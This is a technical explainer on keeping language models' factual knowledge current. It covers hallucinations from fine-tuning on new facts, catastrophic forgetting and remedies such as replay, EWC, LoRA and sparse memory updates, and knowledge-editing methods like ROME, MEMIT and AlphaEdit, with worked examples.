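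The damage extended to seven kinds of fact that were not in the training set, but it was smaller, at up to 6 points instead of 14. Learning where unfamiliar places are can therefore make a model worse at naming the founders of companies. Gekhman and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learns a general habit of answering without knowledge. But they counted every lost answer as a hallucination, including any that the model had forgotten, so the experiment doesn't establish how much of the damage comes from the habit. The experiment also used only one model and questions with short answers, so it doesn't show whether the same damage would occur in other models or with longer answers.

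### Ways to limit the damage

Unknown examples did no harm if training stopped at the peak, because the model had not yet learned most of them. Removing them from the training set prevented most of the damage even over 50 passes. Both remedies suit teaching a model to follow instructions. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 used this insight to keep their instruction examples in line with what the model already knew. But neither remedy helps to update a model, because the purpose of that training is to teach it the unknown facts.

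The researchers also tried replacing the answers to the unknown half of the mixed training set with "I don't know". Their figures imply these results after 50 passes, per 100 test questions:

| Answers to the unknown training questions | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true answers | 39 | 61 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 34 | 21 | 44 |

Wrong answers fell by about 40 and correct ones by only about five. This is an improvement for most uses, but the model learned none of the new facts.

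*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes other research that supports the idea of a learned habit. In 2024, Kang and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions the way the unfamiliar examples in its training set were answered, so it answers confidently if those answers were confident. The 2025 paper also criticizes the earlier studies for mixing different types of knowledge in one training set, and separates them in its own experiments.

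EntiGraph taught a model many new facts without a large rise in false claims, which seems to conflict with the findings of Gekhman and colleagues. But the two studies differ in almost every respect. PaLM 2-S was trained on the same bare questions and answers 50 times, while Llama 3 8B was trained only twice on each of a great many different texts, along with some ordinary web text. Repeating a single wording may be part of what makes new facts harmful. The false summaries by the model trained on the original articles also suggest this, but neither study varied the wording while keeping the facts and the number of repetitions the same.

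### Spillover into unrelated answers

A model may also repeat a newly learned answer where it doesn't belong. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* reports a 2025 finding by Sun and colleagues that learning new facts makes the words of the new answers much more probable, even in unrelated contexts. For example, a model that has just learned about McPhail might name him as the head of another company.

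This error differs from the habit of guessing because the wrong answer comes directly from the new training text. It is also expected, since the same weights serve many prompts. If every training example about a chief executive ends in "Richard McPhail", the network can lower its loss by making that name more probable after any question about a chief executive. Examples that name other companies' chief executives would penalize this shortcut.

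### The training text for a new chief executive

These findings suggest what a developer would have to write to teach a model about the change at Home Depot:

- Reworded announcements: many texts in different styles that give the appointment and its date.
- Both directions: sentences that lead from Home Depot to McPhail and others that lead from McPhail to Home Depot.
- Questions and answers: the forms in which users are likely to ask, such as "Who runs Home Depot?"
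- Linked changes: texts about Broggi as chief financial officer and Campbell as president.
- Consequences: texts that combine facts, for example that Home Depot's chief executive joined the company in 2005.
- History: statements that Decker was chief executive from 2022 until November 2026 and still chairs the board.
- Contrasts: texts about the chief executives of other companies, along with ordinary text from the original training data.
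- Admissions of ignorance: questions that no available source answers, such as the board's private reasons, with "I don't know" as the answer.

Training the model would take less time than writing and checking the texts. If a 500-token announcement needs the same 350-fold expansion as the EntiGraph corpus, it becomes 175,000 tokens, and training Llama 3 8B on them twice would take about a minute on the eight-chip machine.

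The update is less certain to work, because neither EntiGraph nor the study by Gekhman and colleagues tested replacing an old answer. The EntiGraph corpus consisted of obscure texts that mostly added to what the model knew. Gekhman and colleagues avoided invented facts about real people because a model might already know the true answer, and the experiment would then measure how it handles a correction. To learn the new name at Home Depot, a model would have to override what it learned from years of articles about Decker. Even if it can repeat the new name, it may not hold the fact firmly.

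The update would also have to reach the assistant that people use. Yang and colleagues applied EntiGraph to a base model, then taught the model to follow instructions by training it on 250 million tokens of conversations, about 700 times as many as in the two passes over the expanded announcement. A developer who updates the base model would have to repeat such post-training after each update. Training the finished assistant directly risks undoing some of its post-training.

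## Why updates damage what a model already knew

After Gekhman and colleagues trained a PaLM 2 model on thousands of unfamiliar facts, it got many questions wrong that it had always answered correctly before. This is catastrophic forgetting, which McCloskey and Cohen described in much smaller networks in 1989. Several remedies reduce it, but each has a drawback, and some of the knowledge that seems forgotten is still in the model.

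### How a new fact raises the loss on old ones

A network stores all its facts in the same weights, so a change that helps with one fact also affects others. Let $g_{\text{new}}$ be the gradient of the loss on new text, a list of the slopes for all the weights, and $g_{\text{old}}$ the gradient on old text. A training step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta\,g_{\text{new}}$. The loss on the old text then changes by approximately

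$$\Delta L_{\text{old}}\approx-\eta\,g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

which is an increase if the two gradients point in conflicting directions.

Suppose a network has two weights, the gradient of its loss is $g_{\text{new}}=(2,-1)$ on new text and $g_{\text{old}}=(-1,-1)$ on old text, and the step size is 0.1. Training on the new text alone lowers the loss on new text by 0.5 but raises the loss on old text by 0.1. Training on both at once lowers the loss on new text by 0.4 and on old text by 0.1. Pretraining keeps correcting such damage because it mixes many kinds of text, whereas an update on new text alone does not.

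Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, show how the conflict arises in a simplified memory. Each fact has a key, which represents the subject and the question, and a value, which is the answer. A training step on new fact $b$ moves the internal state $h_a$ of old fact $a$ by

$$\Delta h_a=-\eta\,(k_b\cdot k_a)\,\delta_b$$

where $k_a$ and $k_b$ are the two keys and $\delta_b$ is the gradient of the new fact's loss with respect to its own internal state. If the keys have nothing in common, their product is zero and the old fact stays where it was. But questions about the chief executives of two companies are similar. With keys of length 1 and an overlap of 0.5, the old fact moves half as far as the new one. When many new facts push in the same direction, these movements add up.

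### Hidden facts and lost facts

A wrong answer after an update doesn't prove that the model has lost the fact. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that the early steps of new training often disrupt a model's ability to apply its knowledge to a task, while the knowledge itself survives. They call this spurious forgetting, and they substantially reduced it in four settings by freezing the bottom layers of the network during training. Other researchers have restored lost abilities by changing the prompt or briefly retraining the model on a few old examples.

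Palit and colleagues demonstrated this damage clearly with invented biographies. They split the possible answers, such as cities and employers, in half, then gave people in group A answers from one half and people in group B answers from the other. After a small transformer had learned both groups, they fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from group B's half. Recall of group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts. It then partly recovered, although the fine-tuning data never included group A, and finally declined slowly.

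The collapse occurs because training first moves the internal states of all facts towards the half with the new answers. Group A's facts remain distinct from one another, but the network now favours the wrong half when it converts them into words. The shift later interferes with the new facts too, so training partly reverses it. This interference arises because transformers rescale each internal vector to a fixed length, and a large part shared by all facts leaves less room for what is specific to each one.

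The researchers checked this by subtracting the average change in the logits of group A's facts, which removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. So in this experiment, the collapse hid the facts, while the decline came from accumulating changes to individual facts.

Palit and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on facts it had answered correctly. Its recall of those facts collapsed and then recovered when they fine-tuned it on invented people with randomly chosen employers and cities, but fell and never recovered when they fine-tuned it on real products and their manufacturers. The team attributes the lasting loss to hints in the products' names. A car model's name suggests its maker, so the shared shift stays useful and training never reverses it.

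Even then, most of the missing facts were still in the weights. Removing the strongest single direction from the update to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts in both cases. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The repair also removed some new knowledge, but the repaired model recalled more old facts than an unrepaired one with the same accuracy on the new facts.

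News about chief executives probably resembles the products more than it does the invented people, since a company's country hints at its executives' names. If so, longer training might never restore the old facts. A shift towards the new answers could also explain why newly learned names appear in unrelated answers, and could account for some of the errors that Gekhman and colleagues counted as hallucinations. But the evidence comes from one small pretrained model, and the two sets of new facts also differed in other ways.

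### Replaying old examples

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FOREVER*, tested a version that keeps 2 per cent of each earlier task's training data, or about 20 of 1,000 examples. It schedules replay by how far the weights have moved instead of by the number of training steps:

1. The software adds up the size of every weight change and defines the total over the first 24 steps of a task as one "day".
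2. It replays old examples after 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and 30 such days, following research on how people forget.
3. During replay, it also penalizes weights for moving away from their values at the end of the previous task. The penalty is stronger when the weights are changing quickly.

The table gives results for Qwen3-0.6B after it learned two series of 15 tasks. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) protects important weights instead of replaying examples.

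| Training method | Long Sequence: average score | SuperNI: average score | SuperNI: change on earlier tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task after another | 36.0 | 8.2 | −27.4 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 32.9 | −18.6 |
| Replay at fixed intervals | 64.5 | 34.7 | −14.5 |
| FOREVER | 69.4 | 42.1 | −2.9 |
| All tasks together | 77.8 | 48.2 | – |

FOREVER closes most of the gap with training on all tasks together, but basing its replay schedule on human memory adds little. On one SuperNI sequence, the schedule from human research scored 42.5, and doubling the interval each time scored 42.3. Evenly spaced replay scored 40.9, and the human schedule in reverse scored 37.2. Frequent replay early in a task seems to matter more than the exact intervals.

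Replay requires a developer to keep old data, which can raise privacy problems, as Chen and colleagues note. The amount of data to replay also grows with every update. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model may not have the original training text, and would then have to substitute similar text, such as the ordinary web text used in the EntiGraph experiment. FOREVER's results come from tasks such as text classification, so they don't show how well 20 examples would protect thousands of separate facts.

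### Protecting important weights

EWC, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, adds a penalty to the loss on the new data:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the current value of weight $i$, and $\theta_i^*$ is its value before the update. The sum covers all the weights, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. $F_i$, the Fisher information, estimates how important the weight is for the old data:

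$$F_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial\log p(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

$F_i$ is the average squared slope of the log-probability of output $y$ given input $x$, with respect to weight $i$. It is high if small changes to the weight strongly affect the old answers. With $\lambda=1$, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 1 to the loss if $F_i=200$, but only 0.01 if $F_i=2$. Training therefore mainly changes weights that matter less for the old data.

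EWC doesn't need old examples during the update, but estimating $F_i$ requires running the model on them beforehand. It also stores two extra numbers for every weight, which takes about 32 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes per number. The formula treats each weight separately, although a model's answers depend on combinations of weights.

In Feng and colleagues' tests, EWC did better than unprotected training but worse than replay. Using importance estimates like EWC's in the method's own penalty raised FOREVER's score only from 42.5 to 42.7, so they may not be worth computing once a developer uses replay.

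### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the updated matrix is

$$W'=W+AB^{\top}$$

where $A$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, and $B$ has $n$ rows and $r$ columns. The number $r$ is the rank. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, training adjusts

$$16\times(4096+4096)=131{,}072$$

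numbers, about 0.8 per cent of the 16,777,216 in the full matrix. This saves memory during training. It also restricts the update to 16 directions, but every entry of $W'$ can still differ from the original.

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. The table shows how well the models kept their earlier abilities. A higher score means less forgetting.

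| New training | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LoRA rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code | 0.545 | 0.617 | 256 |
| Instruction examples for code | 0.414 | 0.509 | 64 |
| Continued pretraining on mathematics | 0.613 | 0.616 | 256 |
| Instruction examples for mathematics | 0.559 | 0.567 | 256 |

LoRA clearly forgot less on code but had almost no advantage on mathematics at rank 256. It also learned less, so it could have forgotten less simply because its training was weaker. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) tested this explanation and found that LoRA forgot less even when both methods fitted the new task equally well. But with a high learning rate, which makes each training step larger, LoRA could forget more than full fine-tuning.

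LoRA also doesn't prevent damage from repeated updates. In *Data Efficient Adaptation in Large Language Models via Continuous Low-Rank Fine-Tuning*, Han, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained one LoRA addition for Llama 3.1 8B on 15 tasks in turn and got an average accuracy of 45.2 per cent, compared with 77.1 per cent when they trained a separate addition for each task. Separate additions work if the software knows which task a request belongs to, but that is hard to arrange for thousands of changed facts. The models in the FOREVER table also used LoRA, so even the steep losses in its first row occurred with the original weights frozen.

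A developer can combine LoRA with a penalty similar to EWC's. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) tested this combination, which retained about 4 percentage points more of the model's earlier performance than plain LoRA. A stronger penalty reduced forgetting further but made the model learn more slowly or learn less.

### Training on the model's own answers

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning on supplied answers. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, instruction following and programming. Reinforcement learning improved the model on the new task and left these older abilities almost unchanged. Fine-tuning could reach similar scores on the new task, but only by substantially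 weakening the older abilities.

The researchers explain the difference by how far training moves the model's outputs on the new task. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which in one direction is

$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ and $\pi(y)$ are the probabilities of answer $y$ before and after training.

Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, A and B. The model gives A a probability of 0.6, B 0.2, and wrong answers the remaining 0.2. In the ideal case, reinforcement learning removes the wrong answers and keeps the ratio of A to B, which gives 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. The KL divergence from the original model is 0.22. Fine-tuning on examples whose answer is always B raises B's probability to 1, with a divergence of 1.61. Both trained models always answer correctly, but fine-tuning changes the output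 probabilities far more.

In a small image-recognition network, the divergence in the opposite direction, $\text{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$, explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. A measure of weight change that used Fisher information, as EWC does, explained only 58 per cent. For the language models, the KL divergence explained 71 per cent. Developers can calculate the divergence without any old data, so they could use it as a warning of forgetting during an update.

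Training can also limit forgetting without reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning the small network on the correct labels closest to its original outputs caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The language model also forgot little when it was trained only on the correct answers among those it had generated. The important difference is whether the training answers come from the model itself, as they do in what researchers call on-policy training.

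This is a serious limitation for new facts, because a reward can only reinforce an answer the model produces. If the model starts the right answer with "Richard" only once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight attempts will contain it less than 1 per cent of the time. The tasks in *RL's Razor* were skills the model already had to some degree.

On-policy distillation could help. The model still writes its own answers, but a teacher model provides probabilities for the tokens, which are more informative than a single reward. In a 2026 method called SDFT, the teacher is the same model with a worked example in its prompt. With a news report in the prompt instead, the teacher could give a higher probability to a name that the student would hardly ever produce.

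### Updating a few memory slots

Another approach limits the update to weights rarely used for other knowledge. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) replaced one feed-forward layer of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a table of a million memory slots. The model looks up only a few dozen to a little over a hundred slots for each token. Training all the slots that a new fact activates still caused catastrophic forgetting, because some of them also serve general purposes such as grammar.

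The researchers therefore gave each slot $i$ a score borrowed from document search:

$$\text{score}(i)=\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\,\ln\frac{|B|+1}{n_i+1}$$

Here $c(i)$ is the number of times the new text uses the slot, $|B|$ is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, and $n_i$ is the number of those batches that use the slot. With 1,000 batches, a slot used in all of them scores zero. For a slot used in nine, the logarithm is about 4.6. Training changes only the highest-scoring slots, and all other weights stay fixed.

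In the main test, the model was taught 1,000 facts from TriviaQA, one at a time, using paraphrases of each fact and updating 500 slots per step. It learned the new facts at least as well as it did with full fine-tuning or LoRA. Its score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, fell by 11 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for full fine-tuning and 71 per cent for LoRA. These are relative losses, so a score of 20 would fall to about 18 with this method, 2 with full fine-tuning and 6 with LoRA. In a second test, using Wikipedia passages, the model again learned as much as it did with the other methods and forgot much less.

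The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the model with the memory table started with higher scores. The methods also used different algorithms for adjusting the weights, although sparse updating still forgot less when the algorithm was the same. A practical obstacle is that the researchers built the table into the model before pretraining. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) instead added memory layers to models that had already finished pretraining, and reports that they learned quickly and forgot very little. In the same tests, full fine-tuning taught the models little and severely damaged their performance on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems.

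### Which method suits which change

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods, mostly on Qwen3-8B. Four of them were SDFT, ordinary fine-tuning, the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO, and SDPO, which trains a model to prefer its higher-scoring answers. GEPA and ACE rewrite the prompt without changing the weights. Cartridges compresses information into a small addition, and In-place TTT compresses it into temporary weight changes.

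| Kind of change | Test | Most successful method |
|---|---|---|
| New subjects | Software tools, then finance, then biology | SDFT, the only method to finish at or above its starting score on all three |
| Changed facts | Wikipedia changes from November 2025 to February 2026 | GRPO, which improved on changed facts without harming unchanged ones |
| Gradual trends | Predicting share prices from company reports, 2015 to 2020 | SDFT and Cartridges |
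| Changes caused by the model's own actions | Chains of tasks in an email program | No clear winner, with only ACE and fine-tuning tested, on different models |

The result for changed facts is the most relevant to updating, but it is weak. GRPO scored about 0.22 on the last set of changes, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model, but each set had only 50 test questions. GEPA scored highest in the original version of the test, at 0.24, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26.

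SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell even further in that version, from about 0.30 to 0.15. When the researchers removed trivial Wikipedia edits and gave credit for partly correct answers, SDFT and ordinary fine-tuning no longer harmed other facts, but they did not learn the changes either. Much of the apparent forgetting therefore came from the design of the test.

The study also did too little training to show whether fine-tuning can update facts. Each method that changed the weights directly made one pass over 500 examples per period, while a model may need to see a single fact stated hundreds of times to learn it. SDFT was at a further disadvantage because the study replaced its original teacher with the model from the previous stage, which didn't know the new facts.

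It is also unclear what GRPO learned. The paper lists the test facts separately from the 500 training facts. If the two sets don't overlap, training couldn't have supplied the tested answers, and the improvement may reflect better wording or guessing. The share price results are also uncertain. SDFT reached about 62 per cent accuracy on future years, but each year had only 50 test reports, and the accuracy of random guessing on 50 reports has a standard error of 7 percentage points.

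### From small models to deployed assistants

The largest model retrained in these experiments had 13 billion weights, and most had 8 billion or fewer. Shenfeld and colleagues cite research that found larger models and more pretraining make forgetting less severe, but they say it is unknown how their KL rule behaves at frontier scale. Lin and colleagues point out that replay is more complicated for an assistant that has been through several rounds of post-training, because the old examples have to cover its instruction following as well as its general knowledge.

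The experiments were also short. The Wikipedia test covered three rounds of changes, and the main sparse-memory test taught the model 1,000 facts. To keep an assistant current, a developer would have to repeat such updates for years and check after each one that the assistant still declined to answer when it should. Benchmarks of common sense, mathematics and programming would not show whether an update had weakened that behaviour.

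## Changing a single fact in the weights

Further training adjusts weights in many small steps, and the gradient determines which ones change. Knowledge editing instead calculates a change to one or a few matrices for a chosen fact. Most of the methods below belong to a family called locate-then-edit, which began with ROME (rank-one model editing). Meng and colleagues published ROME together with causal tracing, their method for finding the layers that a factual answer depends on.

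### The steps of an edit

ROME changes the second of the two weight matrices in a feed-forward layer. The first matrix produces a list of neuron activations, and the second, $W$, turns that list into the layer's output. ROME treats the whole list of activations as a single key $k$ and the output $Wk$ as the value stored under it, whereas Geva and colleagues gave each neuron its own key and value.

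To make a model complete "Home Depot's chief executive is" with "Richard McPhail", the software would take four steps:

1. Choose a layer. Meng and colleagues picked layer 18 of the 48 in GPT-2 XL, the centre of the range in which causal tracing had found feed-forward layers to matter most.
2. Compute the key. The software runs the model on 20 short random texts that end in "Home Depot", reads the activations at the name's last token and averages them. This makes the key depend less on the words before the name.
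3. Find the value. The software replaces the layer's output at that token with a trial vector, and adjusts the vector by gradient descent until "Richard McPhail" becomes probable. No weights change in this step.
4. Alter the matrix so that the key returns the new value.

The third step also penalizes changes in what the model predicts after "Home Depot is a", because an edit can distort the model's knowledge of the subject. The penalty doesn't always prevent this. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to attribute the video game *Sonic Drift 2* to Microsoft, the model wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office.

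An edit also works in only one direction. To make the model name Home Depot when a user asks which company McPhail heads, an engineer would need a second edit, with a key computed from McPhail's name.

### The rank-one update

The fourth step has an exact solution. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys already in the memory and the columns of $V$ their values. ROME assumes that training has made $W$ the best least-squares fit to them, which means that $WKK^{\top}=VK^{\top}$. The new matrix $W'$ should fit the old pairs as well as possible while returning the new value $v^*$ for $k$ exactly. With a vector of Lagrange multipliers $\Lambda$, the function to minimize is

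$$\tfrac12\lVert W'K-V\rVert^2-\Lambda^{\top}(W'k-v^*)$$

Setting its slope with respect to $W'$ to zero gives $W'KK^{\top}=VK^{\top}+\Lambda k^{\top}$. Subtracting the equation for $W$ leaves

$$(W'-W)\,C=\Lambda k^{\top}\qquad C=KK^{\top}$$

Multiplying by the inverse of $C$ and choosing $\Lambda$ so that $W'k=v^*$ gives the update:

$$W'=W+\frac{(v^*-Wk)(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

The added matrix is a column times a row, so it has rank one, like a LoRA addition with $r=1$ that the software calculates instead of training. The column, $v^*-Wk$, is the gap between the new value and the old one. The row determines how strongly each key triggers the change. For any other key $q$, the output moves by

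$$(v^*-Wk)\,\frac{k^{\top}C^{-1}q}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

The matrix $C$ summarizes which keys ordinary text produces. It is large in directions that many keys share, so its inverse gives those directions little weight, and the edit responds mainly to what is unusual about Home Depot's key. Nobody has a list of all the keys in a model's memory, so the software estimates $C$ by running the model on Wikipedia articles.

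### A worked edit

Suppose keys and values have only two numbers each, $W$ and $C$ are both the identity matrix, and the edit should make key $(1,0)$ return $(0,1)$. The old output is $(1,0)$, so the gap is $(-1,1)$ and the row is $(1,0)$:

$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Key $(0,1)$ has no overlap with the edited key, so it still returns $(0,1)$. Key $(0.6,0.8)$ has an overlap of 0.6, so its output moves by 0.6 times the gap, from $(0.6,0.8)$ to $(0,1.4)$. If this were the key for Lowe's, the edit might change the model's answers about that company.

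Now suppose that ordinary text uses the direction $(0.6,0.8)$ ten times as heavily as the direction at right angles to it:

$$C=\begin{pmatrix}4.24&4.32\\4.32&6.76\end{pmatrix}$$

The row becomes about $(1,-0.64)$. Key $(0.6,0.8)$ now returns $(0.51,0.89)$, much closer to its old value, but key $(0,1)$ returns $(0.64,0.36)$. So $C$ moves the damage to a direction that ordinary text uses less.

### Many edits at once

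ROME inserts one fact at a time. MEMIT, the method in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserts thousands together. If the columns of $K_1$ are the new keys and those of $R$ the gaps between new and old values, the change to a layer's matrix is

$$\Delta=RK_1^{\top}(C_0+K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

where $C_0$ is the average of $kk^{\top}$ over ordinary text, multiplied by a weight that is typically 15,000. A higher weight preserves more of the model's original behaviour but makes the edits less effective.

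*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out that ROME requires the edited matrix to return the new value exactly, while MEMIT only minimizes the squared error, so a MEMIT edit can fall short of the new value. In the worked example, with $C_0$ as the identity matrix, MEMIT's edited matrix would return $(0.5,0.5)$ for the key $(1,0)$, halfway between the old and new values.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, to keep the change to each one small. In GPT-J, these are layers 3 to 8. For each fact, the software first finds a target vector $z$ for the residual stream at the last of these layers, $L$, and then edits the layers in ascending order. Layer $l$ has to contribute

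$$r^l=\frac{z-h^L}{L-l+1}$$

where $h^L$ is the current vector at layer $L$. Layer 3 therefore aims to close one-sixth of the gap, layer 4 one-fifth of what remains, and layer 8 all that is left. If one layer falls short, the later ones make up for it. The software runs the model again after each change, because a change in one layer alters the keys in the layers above.

The three new appointments at Home Depot are difficult for this design because all three edits have "Home Depot" as their subject. They share almost the same key but need different values. A variant called MEMIT-Merge searches for one value that produces all the new answers.

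In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) found that such shared values are fragile. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the value for a single edited fact still gave the right answer after random disturbances of up to about 93 units, compared with only about 23 for a shared value. Rephrasing the prompt as a question or an instruction moved the output by about 26 units on average.

They attribute part of this movement to $C$. Its inverse is very large in directions that are rare in ordinary text, so it magnifies small differences between the keys that two wordings produce. Replacing $C$ with the identity matrix reduced the movement to about 17 units, which was within the shared value's tolerance. Although $C$ protects other facts, it can therefore make an edited fact depend more on its wording.

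### Protecting chosen keys

ROME and MEMIT weigh the new facts against the old ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to remove the conflict by blocking any change that affects a set of protected keys. They collect the keys for 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix $K_0$ and construct a projection $P$, which removes from a vector every part that lies along those keys. Since $PK_0=0$, the protected outputs stay the same:

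$$(W+\Delta P)K_0=WK_0$$

To protect $u=(0.6,0.8)$ in the worked example, the projection is

$$P=I-uu^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}0.64&-0.48\\-0.48&0.36\end{pmatrix}$$

It turns the edited key $(1,0)$ into $(0.64,-0.48)$. Dividing by 0.64, so that the edit still has its full effect, gives the row $(1,-0.75)$. The added matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.75\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&0.75\\1&-0.75\end{pmatrix}$$

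The table compares the three ways of making the same edit.

| Key | Before the edit | ROME, $C$ = identity | ROME, $C$ favouring (0.6, 0.8) | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), edited | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.51, 0.89) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.64, 0.36) | (0.75, 0.25) |

The projection fully protects key $(0.6,0.8)$, but the memory now returns $(0.75,0.25)$ for key $(0,1)$, whose output the first edit left unchanged. This happens because the memory has only two dimensions. Protecting one direction leaves only one for the edit, and key $(0,1)$ lies partly along it. Protecting $(0,1)$ as well would make $P$ zero, so no edit would be possible.

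Edits become more disruptive even before the room runs out, because a new key that resembles a protected one requires a larger change. In the example, the two keys have an overlap of 0.6 and the row has a length of 1.25. If the overlap were 0.99, the length would be about 7, and the edit would disturb unprotected keys far more.

AlphaEdit's full formula also discourages large changes and changes to earlier edits, whose keys form the matrix $K_p$:

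$$\Delta=RK_1^{\top}P\,(K_pK_p^{\top}P+K_1K_1^{\top}P+I)^{-1}$$

The final $I$ limits the size of the change, but the worked example leaves it out. Including it would move the output for key $(1,0)$ only 39 per cent of the way to the new value, giving $(0.61,0.39)$.

### From two dimensions to thousands

Keys in real models are much longer than the two-number keys in the example. A key has 6,400 numbers in GPT-2 XL and 16,384 in GPT-J, according to *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025). Keys for different subjects also overlap very little. Liu and colleagues give a typical overlap of 0.04 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on a scale where identical directions score 1. With $C$ as the identity matrix, one edit would then move another subject's output by about 4 per cent of the gap, compared with 60 per cent for key $(0.6,0.8)$ in the example.

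Small shifts can still add up over many edits. If 10,000 edits had gaps of the same size, and each moved an output by 0.04 times that gap in a direction unrelated to the others, the total shift would be about $0.04\times\sqrt{10{,}000}=4$ times the gap.

Perfect protection doesn't carry over to a model like GPT-J, however, because 100,000 protected keys would normally use all 16,384 dimensions to some degree and leave no direction completely free. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as free if the protected keys hardly use it, meaning that its eigenvalue in $K_0K_0^{\top}$ is at most 0.01.

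Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *FisherEdit* that this threshold blocked only a few dozen directions in an edited layer of Llama 3 8B. Switching off the projection had little effect on whether edits succeeded or on related facts. The penalty on the size of the change mattered much more. When they lowered the threshold to block more directions, the model retained other facts better but more edits failed, because the blocked directions also carried information that the edits needed.

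The trade-off from the two-dimensional example therefore appears in a large model, but only with a stricter projection than AlphaEdit's default. Yang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which penalizes changes to important weights much as EWC does, but switching off the projection directly tests what it contributes.

The two-dimensional picture also describes only the output of one layer. A small shift in that output may have no effect after later layers process it, or it may change the model's answer, so the size of the shift alone doesn't determine how many facts an edit damages.

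### Learned editors and UltraEdit

Another method, MEND, from 2021, trains a second network to calculate edits from the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning would use. For a single token, the gradient for a weight matrix is also a column times a row, made from the layer's input and the slope of the loss at its output. The second network transforms these two vectors into an update. MEND doesn't need causal tracing or $C$, but developers have to train a second network for each model they want to edit.

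RLEdit and UltraEdit, both from 2025, start from the same two vectors. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, describe how they work. For each edit, the software joins the two vectors into one, $z$, and standardizes every number in it:

$$\tilde z=\frac{z-m}{\sigma}$$

Here $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over all edits so far. RLEdit passes the result through a trained second network, which UltraEdit doesn't use. Both then calculate the weight change by ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty on the size of the change. Both methods quickly failed when Ma and colleagues removed the standardization.

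### What an edit costs

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* reports how long four methods took on Nvidia A6000 hardware to make 10,000 edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. The table also includes preparation times from Meng and colleagues and from Gupta and colleagues.

| Method | Preparation | Time for 10,000 edits | Time per edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | Hours to days of training | 98 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
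| Fine-tuning of one layer | None | 29 minutes | 0.2 seconds |
| MEMIT | 36 hours to compute $C$ for six layers | 7.4 hours | 2.7 seconds |
| ROME | About 6 hours to compute $C$ for one layer | 12.3 hours | 4.4 seconds |

MEND was fast, but its 10,000 simultaneous edits had almost no effect on the model's answers. MEMIT spent 6.5 of its 7.4 hours finding the target vectors one after another. Because these searches are independent, better software could run many of them in parallel. ROME's edits can't run in parallel, because each one starts from the matrix that the previous edit produced.

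Editing time also depends on the model and the numerical precision. In *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024), 10,000 MEMIT edits took about 9 hours on GPT-J and 3.6 hours on a LLaMA model at lower precision. AlphaEdit adds little to MEMIT's time because it computes its projection only once per model.

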